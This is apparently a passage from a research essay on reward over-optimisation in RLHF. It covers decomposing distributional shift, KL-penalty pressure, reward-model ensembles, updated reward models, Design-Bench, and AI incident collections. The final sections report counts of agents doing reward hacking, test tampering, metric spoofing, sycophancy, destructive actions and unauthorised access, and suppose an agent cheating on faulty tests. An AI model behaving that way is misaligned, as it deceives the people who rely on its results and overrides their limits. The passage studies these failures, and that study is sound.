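| Arranged shift | Harder familiar cases | Changed labels | Unfamiliar cases | Repair | Accuracy in use |
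|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

(The three middle columns are in percentage points.)

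The method identified the type of shift correctly each time, but its results were a less clear guide to repairs. In the last case, the largest term was for unfamiliar examples, which suggests collecting new data, yet reweighting the old data worked well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary. In the second case, new data recovered less than half of the 17 points lost. Some of that loss may have occurred because older people's employment is harder to predict, however much data a model has.

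The result also depends on how engineers represent the inputs, even when the images are the same. Cai and colleagues examined two classifiers of land use in satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. The first, an ordinary classifier, lost 7.4 points of accuracy, which they attributed entirely to harder and unfamiliar cases. The second used a method called DANN, which learns internal features that look the same in both periods. It lost about 7 points, but they attributed 5.3 of these to changed labels, because DANN had made the new images look familiar without making the classifier better at recognising them.

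The formula from Cai and colleagues can also be applied to selection, though they did not design it for that. In the example of redrawing on hard questions, the grader is wrong on 1.1 per cent of ordinary drafts and 34 per cent of accepted ones. Every accepted draft has the same density ratio, so the shared distribution matches that of the accepted drafts, and the formula attributes the whole rise to harder familiar cases. When best-of-n chooses among 50,000 drafts and nearly always returns a worthless response that occurs once in 10,000 drafts, the formula attributes about 46 percentage points of the rise to familiar cases and 53 to unfamiliar ones. The response was already possible before selection, so this split reflects only how much more common selection made it.

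The method also requires some overlap between the two distributions, compares only two at a time, and works only for measures that are averages over examples.

### Varying the pressure

Gao and colleagues kept each proxy reward model fixed and increased the pressure, and their gold model's score rose, peaked and fell. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive how a fixed error responds to such a change. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy that best trades reward against divergence gives each output y a probability proportional to

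base(y) · e^(r(y)/λ),

where base(y) is its probability under the base model and r(y) is its score. If the reward model overrates an output by N, that output gets an extra factor of e^(N/λ).

Take again the worthless response that makes up one in 10,000 drafts and wrongly scores 1, and suppose that every other draft scores 0.

| KL penalty λ | Share of worthless responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
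| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% |

The reward model's error rate on ordinary drafts is one in 10,000 throughout. A developer who tested at λ = 0.2 would see a minor problem, but halving the penalty to 0.1 would ruin the policy.

The failure in the table clearly depends on pressure, but the pressure is confounded with distributional shift. At λ = 0.1 the worthless response is about 6,900 times more common than under the base model, so the shift has grown too. Varying the pressure can show that the search matters, but not whether the reward model errs because the outputs are unfamiliar.

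Real training may not follow the formula closely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rewards from several methods with the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to that maximum, while three common training methods fell well short. The paper reports no experiments on reward hacking, so the exponential factor describes the ideal policy and does not predict the result of a given training run.

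### Replacing one grader with several

Averaging the scores of several graders is one way to grade more accurately. If the graders' errors are independent, an output that gets too high a score from one grader should not get too high a score from the rest.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built reward models on T5, a language model from Google. They pretrained five copies of T5 that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-back comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 drafts, they chose different drafts more than half the time.

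The researchers then combined five models at a time and used the models' average score to select summaries in best-of-n. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the original policy.

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining runs | 90% |

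Individual errors therefore did some of the damage, and varying the pretraining removed more of them than varying the fine-tuning alone.

Averaging the reward models did not remove other errors. After reinforcement learning against an average of five reward models, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. A policy trained to write factually accurate summaries wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. In each case, the individual reward models had also rewarded the change.

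The lists are the most informative of these cases. In the preference data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so people's choices gave no obvious reason to reward them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training examples, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. This explanation by distributional shift is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting preferences on the new answers. It fits long summaries less well, because people did slightly prefer longer summaries, so the reward models may have learned a real but weak preference that training then exaggerated.

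Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as more reward models are averaged, the expected true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the models' common average. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Adding models therefore solves the problem only if the common average is correct, because any bias in that average remains. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total error is 1.41 for one model and 1.10 for the average of five, and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to 1.00.

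Averaging can therefore help diagnose a failure as well as repair it. If the failure disappears, it probably came from the quirks of one reward model; otherwise, it probably came from something the models share, such as their training data or design. But the model used as the judge can share the errors too. In these experiments, the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a language model that had not been trained on those data, they found more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

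### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

If over-optimisation is a distributional shift, a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes should prevent it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this by retraining the reward model on reweighted examples. On the summarising task, with a policy of 1 billion parameters, this method raised the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to a reference summary from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent.

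The retraining may not account for most of the improvement, because the method also changes the KL penalty. After each round, the researchers measured divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one, so the policy could move further. They tested the parts separately in single runs.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| New KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
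| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Nearly 8 of the 12 points were gained with the original, uncorrected reward model. Letting the policy move further from its starting point improved the summaries, whereas over-optimisation would have made them worse. Much of the gap between ordinary training and the full method must therefore have had another cause.

The weights barely differed. To keep a few examples from dominating, the researchers capped each density ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. An example could therefore count at most 1.0023 times as much as normal, and one that the new policy had made 10⁴⁰ times less likely would still count about 0.91 times as much. In a separate test, the researchers removed the cap and tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights differ far more. Win rates ranged from 70.0 to 74.3 per cent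 with no clear trend. If the improvement came mainly from correcting for shift, a stronger correction should have had a more consistent effect. A retrained reward model might also help because its mistakes differ from those the policy has learned to exploit.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. To save computation, they retrain only a small part of the reward model. They take several answers to the same question and treat the one the reward model scores highest as better than the one it scores lowest, so they use no new human labels.

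On summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3 per cent with an unchanged reward model to 81.6 per cent. On general questions, it raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.2 to 38.2 per cent. Updating the reward model without the hidden states raised the win rate on general questions to only 31.8 per cent and lowered it on summaries to 66.9 per cent. Updating the reward model to keep up with the policy was therefore not enough by itself to produce R2M's gains.

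R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of human preferences from 72.3 per cent to between 77 and 79 per cent. The answers in that test did not come from the changing policy, so the reward model had become a better grader in general, and the higher win rates do not show how much of the improvement came from tracking the shift. R2M also trains the reward model on its own rankings, which provides no independent check on wrong answers that the model ranks highly with confidence.

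Neither experiment shows what fraction of reward hacking the updates remove. The win rates measure overall quality, and the highest achievable rate is unknown. In the reweighting experiment, further rounds raised the win rate to 74.4 and then 74.9 per cent, so the benefit was levelling off. The remaining losses could come from a biased reward model, a small policy or the difficulty of the task.

### A contest that changes one cause at a time

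Maxwell's proposed contest would make the causes easier to separate, because the organisers control the true function. They can corrupt the labels, restrict the program to a region with little data, do both or do neither. Suppose a program's average regret is 1 with neither change, 3 with only corrupted labels, 4 with only the restriction and 9 with both. Corrupted labels alone add 2 and the restriction alone adds 3, but together they add 8. The extra 3 points occur only when both causes are present, so they can't be assigned to either one alone. The same problem arises when someone asks what percentage of a failure was due to shift.

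The contest could also measure rare failures. Maxwell wanted to know whether a program proposes an input whose value is negative less than 0.1 per cent of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 3,000 independent problems without a failure, and the organisers could generate many problems from one function by changing the permitted region. They would have to keep their method of generating functions secret, or contestants could build programs around it. Maxwell also suggested using people's judgements as the function. For example, a program that had seen only tawny cats might have to draw a black one, and people would rate how much the picture looked like a cat.

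The nearest existing counterpart is offline model-based optimisation, in which a program receives a fixed set of designs with their measured scores and has to propose better ones without testing any. Design-Bench, a benchmark by Brandon Trabucco and colleagues (2022), has tasks such as choosing DNA sequences, superconducting materials and the body shapes of simulated robots. It leaves the best known designs out of the training data, so a program has to go beyond the designs it was given.

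The simplest approach is to train a model to predict scores and then adjust a design until its predicted score is as high as possible. The search can then favour designs that the model overrates, yet on several tasks this approach did about as well as more elaborate methods. When the task was to design a four-legged robot's body, however, it produced designs worse than the best in the training data. A method that trains the model to give lower scores to the designs the search reaches did much better on that task. Optimising a learned score can therefore do real harm by exploiting the model's errors, but how much depends on the task.

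Design-Bench treats bad proposals differently from Maxwell's contest. A program submits 128 designs, and the main measure is the score of the best one, so the other 127 can be terrible without lowering the result. In Maxwell's contest, a program makes one guess and may abstain. Design-Bench suits a laboratory that can test many candidates safely, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a program would avoid a harmful action.

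### What incident records can show

Experiments allow comparisons, but an incident record usually describes a single event. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems. In 2022, Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor proposed labelling its incidents by the system's goal, the technology it used and the technical cause of the failure. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and can often work out the technology, but an expert usually has to infer the cause. The scheme therefore distinguishes known causes from potential ones.

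This distinction matters because several causes often fit the same public facts. If a self-driving car fails to recognise an overturned lorry, nobody can tell from a newspaper report whether its training data lacked overturned lorries or included hundreds that the model learned badly. An expert can reasonably label both as potential causes, so counting such labels measures how often experts find an explanation plausible, not how often it is correct.

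A newer and much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, is less certain. It presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, gathered from public posts, and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". A language model sorted the reports into categories, and one report can belong to several.

| Category | Reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 |
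| Other misalignment | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 87 |
| Test tampering | 45 |

Despite the collection's name, only 217 of the reports (6 per cent) have the reward hacking label. Metric spoofing and test tampering are arguably forms of reward hacking too. Including them would bring the total to between 217, if all those reports already have the reward hacking label, and 349 (9.7 per cent), if no report has more than one of the three labels.

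Most of the categories describe what an agent did rather than why, and none of them corresponds to distributional shift or ordinary error. The label "destructive actions" applies to an agent that deletes the wrong folder, whether it was acting on a habit that training rewarded, misreading an unusual set of files, or making a mistake it makes once in a thousand ordinary tasks.

Using a model to label reports adds errors, which matter most for small categories. If the model wrongly applied the reward hacking label to 3 per cent of the other reports, it would create about 100 false cases, nearly half of the 217 reports given that label. The published set includes only reports for which the model's confidence was at least 0.9. This probably removes many doubtful reports, but a model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. The threshold may also favour behaviour that is easy to recognise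 from a post, such as deleting a database, over reward hacking, which often can't be identified without knowing what the grader checked.

The reports also come from people who noticed a problem and chose to write about it. The published ones come from sources such as GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong, so programmers are probably overrepresented. A successful hack may produce no report, because the user sees that the tests have passed and moves on. Since nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, the counts cannot give a failure rate. The reports are more useful as cases to investigate. In the collection, 121 incidents are rated severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and reports of that kind are worth investigating even when they are unverified.

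Some reports might contain enough detail for an experiment. If a GitHub issue gives the model version, the instructions and the state of the code, a researcher could run the task 100 times with the original faulty tests and 100 times with repaired tests. If the agent cheats in 30 of the runs with faulty tests and 2 of the runs with repaired tests, the faulty tests contributed to the cheating. If it cheats equally often in both, the researcher should look for a habit from training or something else unusual in the task.
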